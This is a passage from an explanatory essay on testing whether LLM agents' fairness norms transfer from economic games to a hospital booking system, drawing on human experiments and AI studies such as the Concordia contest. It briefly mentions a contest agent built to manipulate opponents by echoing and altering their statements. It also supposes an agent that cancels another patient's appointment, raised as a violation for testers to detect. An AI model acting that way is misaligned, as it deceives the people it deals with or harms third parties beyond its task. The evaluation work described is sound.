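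DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from an even split under any of the variations. Gemini's choices varied a lot, and it gave away far more when the unit was written "BTC" than when it was written "Bitcoin". Short system prompts made little difference for most models, but the long ones that DeepSeek and Grok use in their products made several models more generous. The hospital's system prompt will probably also be long, so the developer's results with "You are a helpful assistant" may not apply to the agents the hospital will run.

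Answer format is another such detail. When Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) switched four models from open answers to multiple choice in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, the outputs of all four changed significantly in about half of the behavioural games. The source and target applications may well differ in format, because one harness lets the agent write a number while another gives it a menu.

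DeepSeek and Claude would still split evenly if the dictator game were reworded, but that wouldn't show that they are following a social norm. An agent that splits evenly out of habit, whatever it believes about others, would do the same.

### A checklist

A tester can reasonably call a behaviour a norm if the following hold for each model separately:

1. The agents can state correctly what each choice would mean for everyone involved.
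2. The prompt doesn't ask for the behaviour, directly or through a persona.
3. The behaviour stays within a margin fixed in advance when only the labels, order, units, answer format or neutral wording change.
4. It persists when the tester removes the selfish reason for it, such as the responder's power to refuse.
5. It weakens when the agents learn that others have stopped following the rule, and also when they learn that others no longer think anyone should.
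6. What the agents call appropriate, and what they expect of others, fits what they do. The tester collects these answers in separate runs.

The fifth item distinguishes a social norm from a habit or an unconditional principle. If agents pass every item except this one, they have a stable tendency to split evenly, and the developer should describe it that way. Such a tendency could be more useful to the hospital than a norm, because it wouldn't collapse when a few agents misbehaved.

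Few human norms would pass the third and fourth items perfectly. People usually offer more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, and the name of a game can strongly affect how they play it. Larger stakes also changed how people played in the experiment in Northeast India that Polachek and colleagues copied, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sums grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders refused low offers less often. Nobody concludes from these results that people have no fairness norms.

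This is a fair objection to demanding that nothing change at all. On Bicchieri's account, norms are somewhat sensitive to wording because people use it to judge what kind of situation they are in. Calling a game a "community" project may bring a different norm to mind, and an agent that reacts to the name could be doing something similar. But "BTC" and "Bitcoin" describe the same situation. Han and colleagues also point out that human reactions to stakes are usually modest and tend to run in one direction within a game, whereas their models moved in opposite directions, one of them by 64 percentage points. A tester can accept changes that have an understandable reason if, before seeing the results, she writes down which ones she will accept.

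## Using human evidence to choose which applications and cultures to test

Testers can't try every application in every country, so they have to guess which differences are most likely to change what the agents do. Experiments with people are a good source of guesses because language models learned from text that people wrote. If people share differently when they have earned the money or when the recipient is in need, agents may do so too. Some of these guesses will be wrong, as agents may ignore circumstances that matter a great deal to people. Studies of people will also miss some differences that affect agents, such as Gemini treating "BTC" and "Bitcoin" differently.

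### The same people in different games

If half the people in one experiment share equally in a dictator game, and half the people in another contribute to a public goods game, we can't tell whether those who share also contribute, because the two experiments used different people. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) avoided this problem in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* by having the same 72 people play four games at Royal Holloway in England. They dropped 11 whose answers were too inconsistent to measure, which left 61.

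They were testing a well-known model called inequality aversion, in which people dislike having less than others but also dislike having more. If a player gets *x* and the other player gets *y*, the outcome is worth this much to her:

- *x* − α(*y* − *x*) if she has less
- *x* − β(*x* − *y*) if she has more

Here α measures envy and β measures guilt. To find β, Blanco and colleagues asked people to choose between £20 for themselves and nothing for the other player, or a smaller, equal amount for each. Someone who finds £12 each exactly as good as keeping £20 has a β of 0.4, since 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 12. The researchers worked out α from the lowest offer a person would accept in the ultimatum game.

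The model can then predict what the same person will do in a public goods game. Two players had £10 each, and every pound contributed paid 70 pence to each of them. A player who contributes a pound therefore loses 30 pence, while the other gains 70. If she is ahead, her lead shrinks by a pound, which makes up for the lost 30 pence only if her β is above 0.3. The model therefore predicts that anyone with a lower β will contribute nothing.

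The totals fit this prediction well, because 20 people had a β below 0.3 and 17 people contributed nothing. But most of the 17 were not among the 20:

| | Contributed nothing | Contributed something |
|---|---|---|
| **β below 0.3** | 7 | 13 |
| **β above 0.3** | 10 | 31 |

People with a low β contributed in 65 per cent of cases and the others in 76 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

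The model had the reverse problem in another game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves after seeing the other's move. It predicted that 20 people would defect against a partner who had cooperated, but 38 did. Still, β gave some indication of who would defect, since 16 of the 20 people with a low β defected, compared with 22 of the other 41.

Averaging over several AI models can mislead a tester in the same way. When three of six models split money evenly and three treat equally sick patients alike, the averages match even if they are different models.

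Correlations between all pairs of decisions in the four games ranged from −0.03 to 0.49. The highest was between generous offers in the ultimatum game and repaying a partner's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The dictator choice and the ultimatum offer had a correlation of only 0.13. Blanco and colleagues suggest that different games bring out different motives, so a measure taken in one game should work only for games where the same motives dominate. They add that it is hard to know in advance which games those are.

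Larger samples provide the best evidence for a general disposition. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected decisions from more than 1,400 people and found that those who paid to help others in one game tended to do so in other games and months later. This tendency, which they called the "cooperative phenotype", didn't extend to punishing people who break norms. Researchers have since found similar stability among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues, 2016) also reports that people fall into a few consistent types across two-player games.

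These findings are compatible with the weak correlations at Royal Holloway. A correlation of 0.4 is a real tendency but accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between people. The cooperative phenotype is also a willingness to give something up for somebody else, and an agent that allocates appointments gives up nothing, whoever gets the early slot. Even if agents had such a disposition, the hospital might not learn much from it about how they would rank patients.

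### From games to everyday behaviour

Moving from a game to a workplace is a larger step than moving from one game to another. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) tested whether behaviour in games carries over to life outside the laboratory. The study involved 363 people in London, most of them current or former students, who came to the laboratory on three days of the same week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games for money: versions of the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, and of the trust game, in which one player sends money that is tripled before the other receives it and decides how much to return.

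The key test came on the third day, when a research assistant met each participant leaving the building with £30 in notes and coins and asked for one of five things. Of those asked to help carry two boxes to the basement, 88 per cent agreed, and 70 per cent of those asked to lend their phone did so. The rest were asked to donate to a children's charity (58 per cent gave something), an environmental charity (33 per cent) or the laboratory's own research (50 per cent).

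Behaviour in the games barely predicted who would help or give outside them. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between game decisions and behaviour outside the games, and only one was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Decisions in different games did correlate with each other, in 32 of 48 comparisons, so people weren't choosing at random.

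The test could have missed a modest link. Each of the five situations involved only 44 to 73 people, so a correlation had to reach about 0.23 to 0.30 to be significant. Almost everyone agreed to carry the boxes, which left little variation for the games to predict. However, each game's correlations switched between positive and negative across situations without any pattern, as one would expect if there were no link.

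The version published four years later, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), added a meta-analysis of earlier research. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) report in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* that 39.7 per cent of the correlations between laboratory and field behaviour in the meta-analysis were significant. The average correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation between people. That average may be too high, since researchers are more likely to publish a link than the absence of one.

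Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to make a game better at predicting behavior outside the lab. They started from an ordinary dictator game, in which a student can anonymously share money from the experimenter with another student, and in three steps made it more like giving to charity. The recipient became someone in real need, the participants earned the money they could give away, and they dealt with someone face to face. A few days after playing, the participants walked across a university square where a woman was collecting for a charity. Some weeks later, they received an email with a link to information about volunteering.

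As the experimenters added these features, the game's correlation with donations rose sharply, but its correlation with interest in volunteering did not rise. The changes had made the dictator game a better measure of giving money to a charity collector, which it now closely resembled, but not of generosity in general. That is less interesting as a finding about human nature, but it is useful to the hospital, which needs a test that resembles allocating appointments and doesn't need to know whether its agents are fair in general.

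A resemblance can also depend on local custom. Lesorogol (2007), in *Bringing Norms In*, found that people in Kenya changed how much they gave in a dictator game when she presented it as a familiar kind of sharing. This fits Bicchieri's account, because a familiar occasion brings a particular norm to mind, while dividing a visiting researcher's money with an anonymous stranger has no obvious counterpart in village life. The hospital's agents may also allocate differently if their prompt mentions triage (sorting patients by urgency) instead of a neutral "allocation task".

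Both sceptics and defenders of social preference games can explain away awkward results unless someone has said beforehand what a game should predict. Defenders can say that a game was never meant to predict the behaviour it failed to predict, and almost any analogy can be used to explain a success. Researchers have linked these games to fishing for shrimps, drinking beer and registering books in a library. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, therefore drew up a guide to what specialists expect the games to predict. As part of this work, they read 52 articles from five leading economics journals, 34 of which named at least one setting outside the laboratory.

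Health care came up in four of the 18 articles that linked a dictator game to such a setting, but not for the ultimatum, trust or public goods games. Articles on the ultimatum game more often mentioned labour relations and firms' pricing decisions, though there were only five of them. These are the experts' expectations and could be mistaken, but they suggest that a dictator game would have been more useful to the hospital than the developer's bargaining game.

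### How people differ between societies

The 50–50 split is less universal than experiments in university laboratories suggest. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and small farmers. The average offer ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) describes the Machiguenga as farmers who cooperate mainly within the family, so they may have found it odd to be expected to share with an anonymous stranger.

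Offers tended to be higher where people bought and sold more in markets, and where they depended more on working with people outside the family to make a living. Fifteen societies are too few to separate these two factors from everything else that differed. The factors are still more useful to a tester than a list of countries, because she can ask whether the people in her target setting are used to dealing with strangers.

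Two decades later, *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) measured cooperation with one simple game in 125 countries, using nationally representative samples totalling more than 50,000 people. Each participant was paired with a stranger from the same country and could cooperate, at a cost, or defect. If both cooperated, the researchers donated to a climate charity. Overall, 69 per cent cooperated, but national rates ranged from 28 to 92 per cent.

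A claim about how much people cooperate would therefore not carry over between many pairs of countries. Cooperation rates were higher in richer countries (the correlation with the logarithm of GDP per person was 0.62), in countries with better-functioning institutions, and where people generally trusted others. They were lower where family ties had historically been tight. Andre and colleagues don't claim that any of these factors causes cooperation, and they expect that many of them developed alongside it. The choice of charity may also have affected the results, because someone who cares little about the climate has little reason to cooperate in this game, even if she is willing to help her neighbours.

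The most practical finding for testers is that cooperation rates differed more between countries whose answers to the World Values Survey also differed more. They could use this measure of cultural distance to pick one target close to the source setting and one far from it. But a country can contain several cultures. Andre and colleagues also compared migrants living in the same country and found that cooperation differed more between groups with more distant ancestry. A hospital in a large city may serve several such groups.

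Spadaro and colleagues (2022), however, found no significant differences between societies in a meta-analysis of more than 1,500 studies of cooperation going back to 1958. Andre and colleagues note that about 85 per cent of those studies used students and 80 per cent used Western samples. The experiments also differed in group size, payment, and whether players could talk to or punish each other, so Spadaro and colleagues had to adjust for the design before they could compare countries. Both results could be right, because students in Western countries may cooperate at similar rates even if whole populations don't, and differences between tasks can hide differences between societies. A tester who changes the country should therefore keep the task the same.

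A behaviour can also be more common in one country than in another and still respond to circumstances in the same way in both. Romano and colleagues (2021) had about 18,000 people from 42 countries play a prisoner's dilemma online. According to Andre and colleagues' summary, levels of cooperation varied systematically between countries, but the tendency to cooperate more with members of one's own group was widespread and about equally strong everywhere. In the terms used for agents, the response claim about group membership carried over between countries, but the level claim about how much people cooperate did not.

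Other responses, such as how people use the power to punish, do depend on the society. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with university students in 15 countries and let them pay to reduce other players' earnings. In some places, players also punished those who had contributed *more*. This antisocial punishment was most common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law, and it was closely related to differences in cooperation between countries. So giving people the power to punish may support a norm of cooperation in one country and weaken it in another. If the hospital plans to let staff overrule or penalise its agents, it shouldn't assume that they will use this power to enforce the developer's intended rule.

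None of these games involves people with unequal claims, which is the hospital's main problem. Surveys of fairness views, such as those by Almås and colleagues in 60 countries, are more relevant because they measure which inequalities people accept as fair.

### Does the situation matter more than the society?

A tester who can afford only a few trials has to choose between covering more situations and covering more societies. The Global Study of Everyday Norms varied both, with more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rating 15 everyday behaviours, such as talking, flirting or reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) describe the data in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* and use them to test LLMs, which underestimated the differences between societies by more than half.

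With data of this kind, one can compare how far a judgement moves when only the situation changes with how far it moves when only the society changes. Here is an invented example on the study's scale, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5. People in two societies rate letting somebody in pain go to the front of a queue:

| | Clinic | Bakery | Difference between situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Society A** | 1.8 | −1.2 | 3.0 |
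| **Society B** | 0.8 | −1.4 | 2.2 |
| **Difference between societies** | 1.0 | 0.2 | |

On average, the rating moves by 2.6 points between situations and by 0.6 between societies. If these were real data, the tester should probably spend her money on more situations. But the averages don't show that the two societies differ five times as much about the clinic as about the bakery. A tester who compared them only at the bakery would conclude that culture hardly matters.

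The real data give reasons to expect such patterns. Eriksson and colleagues note that laughing is appropriate at a party and out of place at a funeral, and that differences between societies can vary by behaviour. A society that is relaxed about one behaviour may be strict about another, so a tester can't use a single ranking of countries from strict to lenient for every norm. Ratings also tended to vary more across the scenarios in more developed societies. Societies therefore seem to differ in how much the situation affects their ratings, as well as in how high those ratings are overall.

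People who share a language can have different norms, as with the hospitals in Madrid and Lima. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but their ratings differed.

Most participants in the study were university students. In the 54 societies with enough students to check, the students' average ratings correlated with those of the full sample at 0.98 across societies for the average scenario. This is limited evidence that non-students would give similar ratings, because students made up most of the full sample. Patients in a waiting room are likely to be older than the participants, and they have more at stake than someone filling in a questionnaire about newspapers.

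### Choosing what to test

Before trying a new country, a tester should vary five features of the task: who is entitled to what, the stakes, anonymity, the power to punish, and local precedent. All five have changed how people behave in experiments, and all five are likely to differ between a bargaining game and a hospital. The hospital could vary them as follows:

- To vary entitlement, give one patient a stronger claim, such as greater need or an earlier request.
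- To vary the stakes, compare a routine check-up with an appointment where a delay could do lasting harm. In the experiment in Northeast India, people offered smaller shares as the sums grew.
- To vary anonymity, tell the agents in some runs that patients and staff will see who made each decision, and in others that nobody will.
- To vary the power to punish, let patients appeal in some runs and not in others. In the London experiment, 37 per cent of people gave nothing as dictators, but only 3 per cent offered nothing when the other player could refuse.
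- To vary local precedent, describe the task once in neutral terms and once by the name that staff at the hospital use for it.

If each of the five features has two versions, testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32 conditions. Changing one feature at a time takes only six, including the original, but will miss features that matter only in combination. For instance, agents might put the sicker patient first only when a delay is dangerous, so the hospital should at least add one condition that changes both need and stakes.

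The results can then guide the choice of societies. If the right to appeal changes what the agents do, the hospital test should include a society where people use such powers differently, such as, judging by the experiments on punishment, a country with a weaker rule of law. If need makes the difference, the test should include societies that differ in how much weight they give to need. Adding one culturally close society and one distant one to the original raises the number of conditions from seven to 21, compared with 96 for the full set of combinations.

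## Testing the norm in other applications

If the hospital moved the agents straight from the 100-dollar game to its booking system and they stopped treating people evenly, it wouldn't know why. The cause could be the medical framing, the appointments that can't be split, the messages between agents or the software. A tester can narrow it down by changing the application one step at a time while keeping the models, the language and the group of agents the same. The language has to stay the same because its effect may differ between games.

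### From the game to the clinic in four steps

| Step | What changes | What the hospital's agents could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Same game, new story** | Only the wording | Two agents, each acting for a department, divide 100 hours of clinic time between them |
| **New game, same norm at stake** | The rules and payoffs | Two agents decide together which of two patients gets the only free appointment |
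| **Negotiation over several turns** | The agents exchange messages before they decide | Two agents bargain over a week's appointments |
| **Task with tools** | The agents act through software | Two agents read patients' requests and enter bookings in a copy of the hospital's system |

Each new application needs its own equivalent of an even split. If agents are assigning a single appointment, an even split could mean that each of two equally urgent patients gets it in about half of the runs. Agents that always choose the patient listed first would fail this test, even though they might divide 100 hours evenly.

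A new story for the same game can change what agents do. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, a study that gives social dilemmas realistic moral settings, cites earlier work by Lorè and Heydari in which a game's context influenced the models' decisions. The tester should therefore write several stories for each game, because with only one she can't tell whether the agents reacted to the medical setting or to a detail of her wording.

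She should run the later steps even if the agents fail an earlier one. Two agents with one appointment to give away may favour the first name on the list, but take turns once they have a whole week to bargain over.

Testers should set some applications aside until the end of testing. When a tester rewrites a prompt because the agents failed a task, she fits the prompt to that task, so later success on it is weak evidence that the prompt will work on others. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) gives an example. Suppose people dividing $20 in a dictator game give away between $6 and $9. A model told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 will match them, and it will also match a second group of people playing the same game. But the instruction is useless when there is only $5 to divide. A prompt that describes the model as "self-interested but fair" might produce the same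 offers and would still make sense with $5. The tester can't find out which prompt is better by collecting more data from the $20 game.

### The Concordia contest

The organisers of a 2024 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hid their test scenarios in this way. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results. Concordia is a simulation in which agents state in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "game master" works out what happens. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the agents differed only in the harness around it.

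The scenarios came from five games:

- **Reality Show.** Contestants talk and then play a prisoner's dilemma or one of two related games, chicken (each player wants the other to give way) and stag hunt (cooperation pays best, but only if the others cooperate too).
- **Pub Coordination.** Friends prefer different pubs but want to spend the evening together, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- **Haggling.** Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices.
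- **Labor Collective Action.** Workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, wages rise for everyone, but a worker who stays on the job keeps earning in the meantime.
- **State Formation.** The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers happy.

For two months, the teams could test their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final versions on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. The time, the place, the number of players and the strategies of the other characters could all be new, but the five games were the same. The contest therefore tested whether agents could handle a familiar game in a new story with new partners, which is the first step in the table. It provides no evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar games.

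The organisers also varied how many players were copies of the submitted agent. In "resident" scenarios the copies were the majority. In "visitor" scenarios most players followed a strategy written by the organisers, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or cooperating only if others did.

Each agent was scored on how well it did for itself. Scores were rescaled so that 0 was the lowest possible in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.43, although agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. The organisers ranked the agents mainly by Elo, the rating system used in chess, in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. The top agent was rated 1588, and a simple baseline called the "rational agent" was rated 1477. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 111 points means the higher-rated agent should come out ahead about 65 per cent of the time. Only five agents did significantly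 better than the baseline.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios where agents had to persuade others, negotiate, coordinate, follow a convention or discourage antisocial behaviour. Following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour are close to what people do when they maintain a norm.

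Smith and colleagues don't report the correlation between results on the public scenarios and results on the hidden ones, which is the number a tester would most like to have. They say that several participants saw their agents score markedly higher on the public scenarios, and they suggest that the teams may have overfitted, meaning that they tuned their agents to the scenarios they could see. This is quite plausible, because the teams could submit an agent every day and watch its score. But the hidden scenarios may also have been harder, and we can't separate the two explanations using participants' recollections.

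The final round gives some idea of how much new partners can matter. The five agents with the highest Elo ratings on the hidden scenarios played against each other and the baseline. MegaMind, an agent that switched between "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, had ranked first on the hidden scenarios but came last by Elo in the final, behind the baseline, though three other ranking methods put it fourth of six. The winner of the final had ranked fourth. A tester who had chosen the top-rated agent from the hidden scenarios would have chosen badly, although some reshuffling was to be expected because the five ratings had been within 26 points of each other.

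Smith and colleagues also tried to predict an agent's scores from the game, its role and the skills that a scenario required. Overall, this worked better than guessing the agent's average score every time, though it worked worse for some agents. Knowing what a new application requires may therefore help forecast how an agent will do in it, but the forecast needs checking for each agent.

### What a cooperation score measures

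The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent would do well only if it found opportunities for mutual gain. The score is therefore a reasonable measure of skill at cooperating but a poor measure of norms, because a selfish agent that understands the scenario also has good reason to cooperate. The agent that finished third in the final rated each possible action from 0 to 10 for how much it stood to lose, and chose the action with the smallest expected loss. This procedure takes no explicit account of fairness or what others expect.

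The agents' names are no guide either. One team described its agent, "peace_agent", as a manipulator that echoed and altered its opponents' statements to confuse their reasoning. Another agent, "FairAltruisticV2", ranked 21st of 26 by Elo.

A low score doesn't show that a norm is missing. Suppose an agent joins every strike and urges its colleagues to join too, but none of them do. It will lose wages and score badly, even though it follows a norm of solidarity more faithfully than any other agent. An agent that lets others strike and collects the higher wage could score better.

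Anyone using scenarios like these to study norms should record the agents' behaviour as well as their payoffs, such as who went on strike, what share each merchant offered, and who objected when somebody broke a promise. Some scenarios should also be ones where following the norm lowers the agent's payoff. If cooperation always gives the highest payoff, agents with a norm and agents without one will behave alike.

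### Teaching a norm in one game and testing it in others

Researchers can also study transfer by giving agents a norm on purpose, because they then know what the agents learned from and can check where else the norm appears. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral principles. Some rewards were utilitarian, based on the total welfare of both players, and others were deontological, based on whether the agent had respected a duty. The training could also make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy. Certain moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games (games whose payoffs fit in a small table).

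*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training was long and the test games were similar to the training game, which makes it hard to prove that the model learned anything general. It also criticises the focus on the model's choices, because choices alone reveal little about its reasoning.

The objection is strong. In Bicchieri's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always raises the players' total by 2, from 4 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the other defects. An agent that has learned to maximise total welfare will therefore always cooperate, but so will an agent that has only learned to pick the option called "cooperate". We can't distinguish the two agents by their choices in the training game, or in any other game in which cooperation always raises the total.

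In one invented game, two nurses share a phone. Both gain 4 if somebody answers it, but whoever answers loses 2.

| | Other answers | Other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer** | 2, 2 | 2, 4 |
| **Don't answer** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

The total is 6 if exactly one nurse answers, 4 if both do and 0 if neither does. An agent that cares about total welfare won't answer the phone when it knows its partner is answering, but an agent with a habit of helping will. Testers looking for new games that involve the same norm should include some in which the rival explanations lead to different choices.

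*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler training method. It defines a selfish agent and a moral agent with mathematical formulas, calculates each agent's best choices in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves after the other, and trains GPT-4o to make those choices. Both agents have the same fixed beliefs about what other players will do, so the training examples include no cases of an agent changing its behaviour because others stop cooperating. A model could learn a moral preference from these examples, but not the conditional part of a social norm.

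The developer's agents split money evenly without any special training, so successful training is not evidence about them. Their untrained tendency may disappear in another game even if a norm learned over thousands of rewarded rounds survives. Training can also have side effects. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* notes earlier findings that moral training can encourage cooperation but leave models easier for selfish partners to exploit.

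Manning and Horton tried to predict how people play games by changing only GPT-4o's prompt. In their first game, two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote prompts that described different depths of this reasoning and chose the mixture that made GPT-4o's answers most similar to those of fewer than 200 people.

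They then tested the mixture on variants of the game, where it predicted people's choices better than GPT-4o did without special instructions. For comparison, they fitted prompts with no theory behind them, such as personalities borrowed from historical figures or instructions to choose particular numbers. These sometimes matched people well in one variant but failed in others. In four new games, with numbers from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7, the prompts based on reasoning reduced the prediction error by 53 to 73 per cent, while the others often did no better than using no special prompt.

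For the final, much larger experiment, Manning and Horton created 883,320 games by combining several features, such as the range of choices and the size of the bonus. They drew 1,500 of these at random and had 4,500 people play them. Some games were cooperative, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. In the average game, the agents assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as a game-theoretic equilibrium did.

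None of this shows that a fairness norm carries over, because the prompts were about strategic reasoning and the measure of success was similarity to people. But the hospital can use Manning and Horton's method of random sampling. They drew the 1,500 games at random from a list fixed in advance, so their results apply to the whole list within a known margin of error. They claim no guarantee for games outside it.

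The hospital could make its own list of cases. Combining twelve clinics, five differences in urgency between two patients, four ways of requesting an appointment and three levels of shortage gives 720 kinds of cases. If the tester draws 100 of them at random, runs each once, and the agents follow the rule in 90, the rate for the full list is probably between 83 and 94 per cent. She would have no basis for this range if she had picked the cases because they interested her. The result also doesn't apply to an emergency department that isn't on the list.

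### From answering to acting

An agent can complete every test so far by giving a sentence or a number. The hospital's agents will have to search records, read requests and make bookings, and an agent that answers a question correctly may still act in a way that doesn't match its answer. Participants in the Concordia contest often saw mismatches between what their agents said in conversation and what they then did.

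CASA, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), examined this for agents that use websites. The tasks took place in online shops and discussion forums, and some of the requests or web pages conflicted with a cultural or social norm. The models did much better when answering questions than when acting as agents on a website. The models are now two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the comparison between answering and acting is still worth copying.

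The hospital could ask the agents which patient should go first, then have them book appointments for the same cases. In an invented example with 100 pairs of patients, the agents say in 95 cases that the sicker patient should go first, but book her first in only 70. The tester should then check the record of what the agents opened and clicked in the cases where the answer and the booking differ. If they never opened the page that shows how urgent a case is, they had no chance to act on need, and a change to the harness might solve the problem. If they read the page and still gave the slot to the healthier patient, they did not follow the norm they had endorsed.

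A tool task also allows some violations that are impossible in a game. For instance, an agent could give a patient an early slot by cancelling somebody else's appointment. The tester should therefore compare the whole booking list before and after each run, because checking only the two patients in the case would miss the person whose appointment was cancelled.

### Do models have stable traits?

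If a model had stable character traits, a tester might be able to measure them once and predict the model's behaviour in many applications. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* that some models do have such traits, but that question-and-answer tests are a bad way to find them.

They first gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two well-known sets of questions about bias and the treatment of social groups. They presented the answer options in 11 formats, such as letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. They ran each of the resulting 22 versions five times. For every model and topic, they calculated what share of the variation in the score was due to the version. The median share was between 55 and 90 per cent, depending on which of four scores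 they used.

These figures are less serious than they sound. Each calculation used the same model and questions throughout, so apart from format, only chance differences between repeated runs could change the scores. The result shows that format matters more than chance, but not that it matters more than the choice of model. Even if format had no effect, 22 versions with five runs each would produce a figure of about 19 per cent on average. Some of the changes were also small in absolute terms. GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score for physical appearance was 57 times as far from zero in one version as in another, but the two scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1.

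The effect on rankings is more serious. Models often moved across the full range of ranks when only the format changed, so a claim about which model is fairest could be true for lettered answers and false for bulleted ones.

Tang and colleagues then used the questions to start conversations between two copies of the same model. Each copy answered, saw the other's answer and answered again. One copy had an identity, such as "a Black physician", and the other had none. The researchers measured how often an agent that disagreed with its partner switched to the partner's answer. They tested eight models on questions from three benchmarks, which produced 8 million transcripts.

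Some patterns appeared in all three benchmarks. The researchers tested eight models with six identities, telling the agent that it was, or represented, a person who was Black, white, older, young, female or male. In 10 of the 48 combinations of model and identity, the identity had a significant effect on all three benchmarks, each time making the agent hold on to its answer more firmly. Most of these involved the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity instead, only GLM 4.7 Flash consistently gave more weight to a Black partner than to a white one.

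That is more agreement than chance would easily produce, and it supports a response claim that, in certain models, a given change of identity moves behaviour in the same direction across different sets of questions. But 38 of the 48 combinations showed no such consistency. The application also changed very little, because every test was a short conversation between two agents about a question. And holding on to an answer isn't a fairness norm, even if it is unfair for an agent to become more stubborn because of an identity irrelevant to the question.

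Tang and colleagues used a single prompt format for all the conversations, with no list of options and with the reasons before the answer. They say that any effect of the format cancels out because they always compare two conditions with the same format. This is true only if the format affects both conditions equally. Suppose agents switch in 40 per cent of cases without an identity and in 34 per cent with one. If a list of options raised both rates to 60 per cent, the 6-point difference would disappear. The researchers showed that format can change scores dramatically, but they did not test whether their signatures also appear in other formats.

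*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models' behaviour changes with the prompt. The study gave models emotions either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by changing the model's internal activity while it was working. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, was made "sad", it rejected more unfair offers in the ultimatum game and gave away more in the dictator game. "Disgust" also led to more rejections. People respond in similar directions, but the effects of the prompts were often extreme. For instance, with even mild fear in the prompt, the model never chose to gamble.

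These results count against a level claim. If a sentence about sadness changes how much the model gives away, nobody can predict how generous it will be in another application without knowing what the prompts there will contain. In a clinic, for example, the prompts will contain messages from worried and unhappy patients.

These results are weaker evidence against a claim about how models respond, since more sadness led to more generosity in the dictator game, much as it does in people. But the same study also tested a more realistic task, in which the model decided how much assistance to give welfare recipients. Describing sadness in the prompt had no consistent effect there. Inducing sadness by changing the model's internal activity raised the amounts, but so did inducing anger, which makes people give less. So even the direction of a response in a game may not carry over to an application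 that also involves helping someone. The direction also changed in the prisoner's dilemmas with rescaled penalties, where a cooperative persona raised some models' cooperation at one scale and lowered it at another.

Tang and colleagues changed the questions and kept the prompt format, while Tak and colleagues changed the prompt and studied individual decisions by a single agent, mostly in one small model. Both can be right, because a model may react to identities in the same direction across many questions and still be much more generous after a sad message than after a neutral one. To find out whether a trait is stable enough to rely on, a tester has to change the questions and the prompt in the same test. The hospital could compare equal need with unequal need in the money game and in the booking task, and run each comparison with two answer formats and with both neutral and distressed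 messages, which makes 16 conditions. If greater need moves the agents towards the needier party in all eight comparisons, the hospital has evidence for a response claim that covers both applications, even if the rates differ widely between them.

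## Changing the language, the persona and the model

Once the tester knows how the agents handle bookings, she can keep the task the same and ask whether they would behave the same way for a hospital in another country. Researchers usually simulate the change of country by writing the prompt in another language, giving the agent a persona from a named society, or using a model built in another country.

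### Three stand-ins for culture

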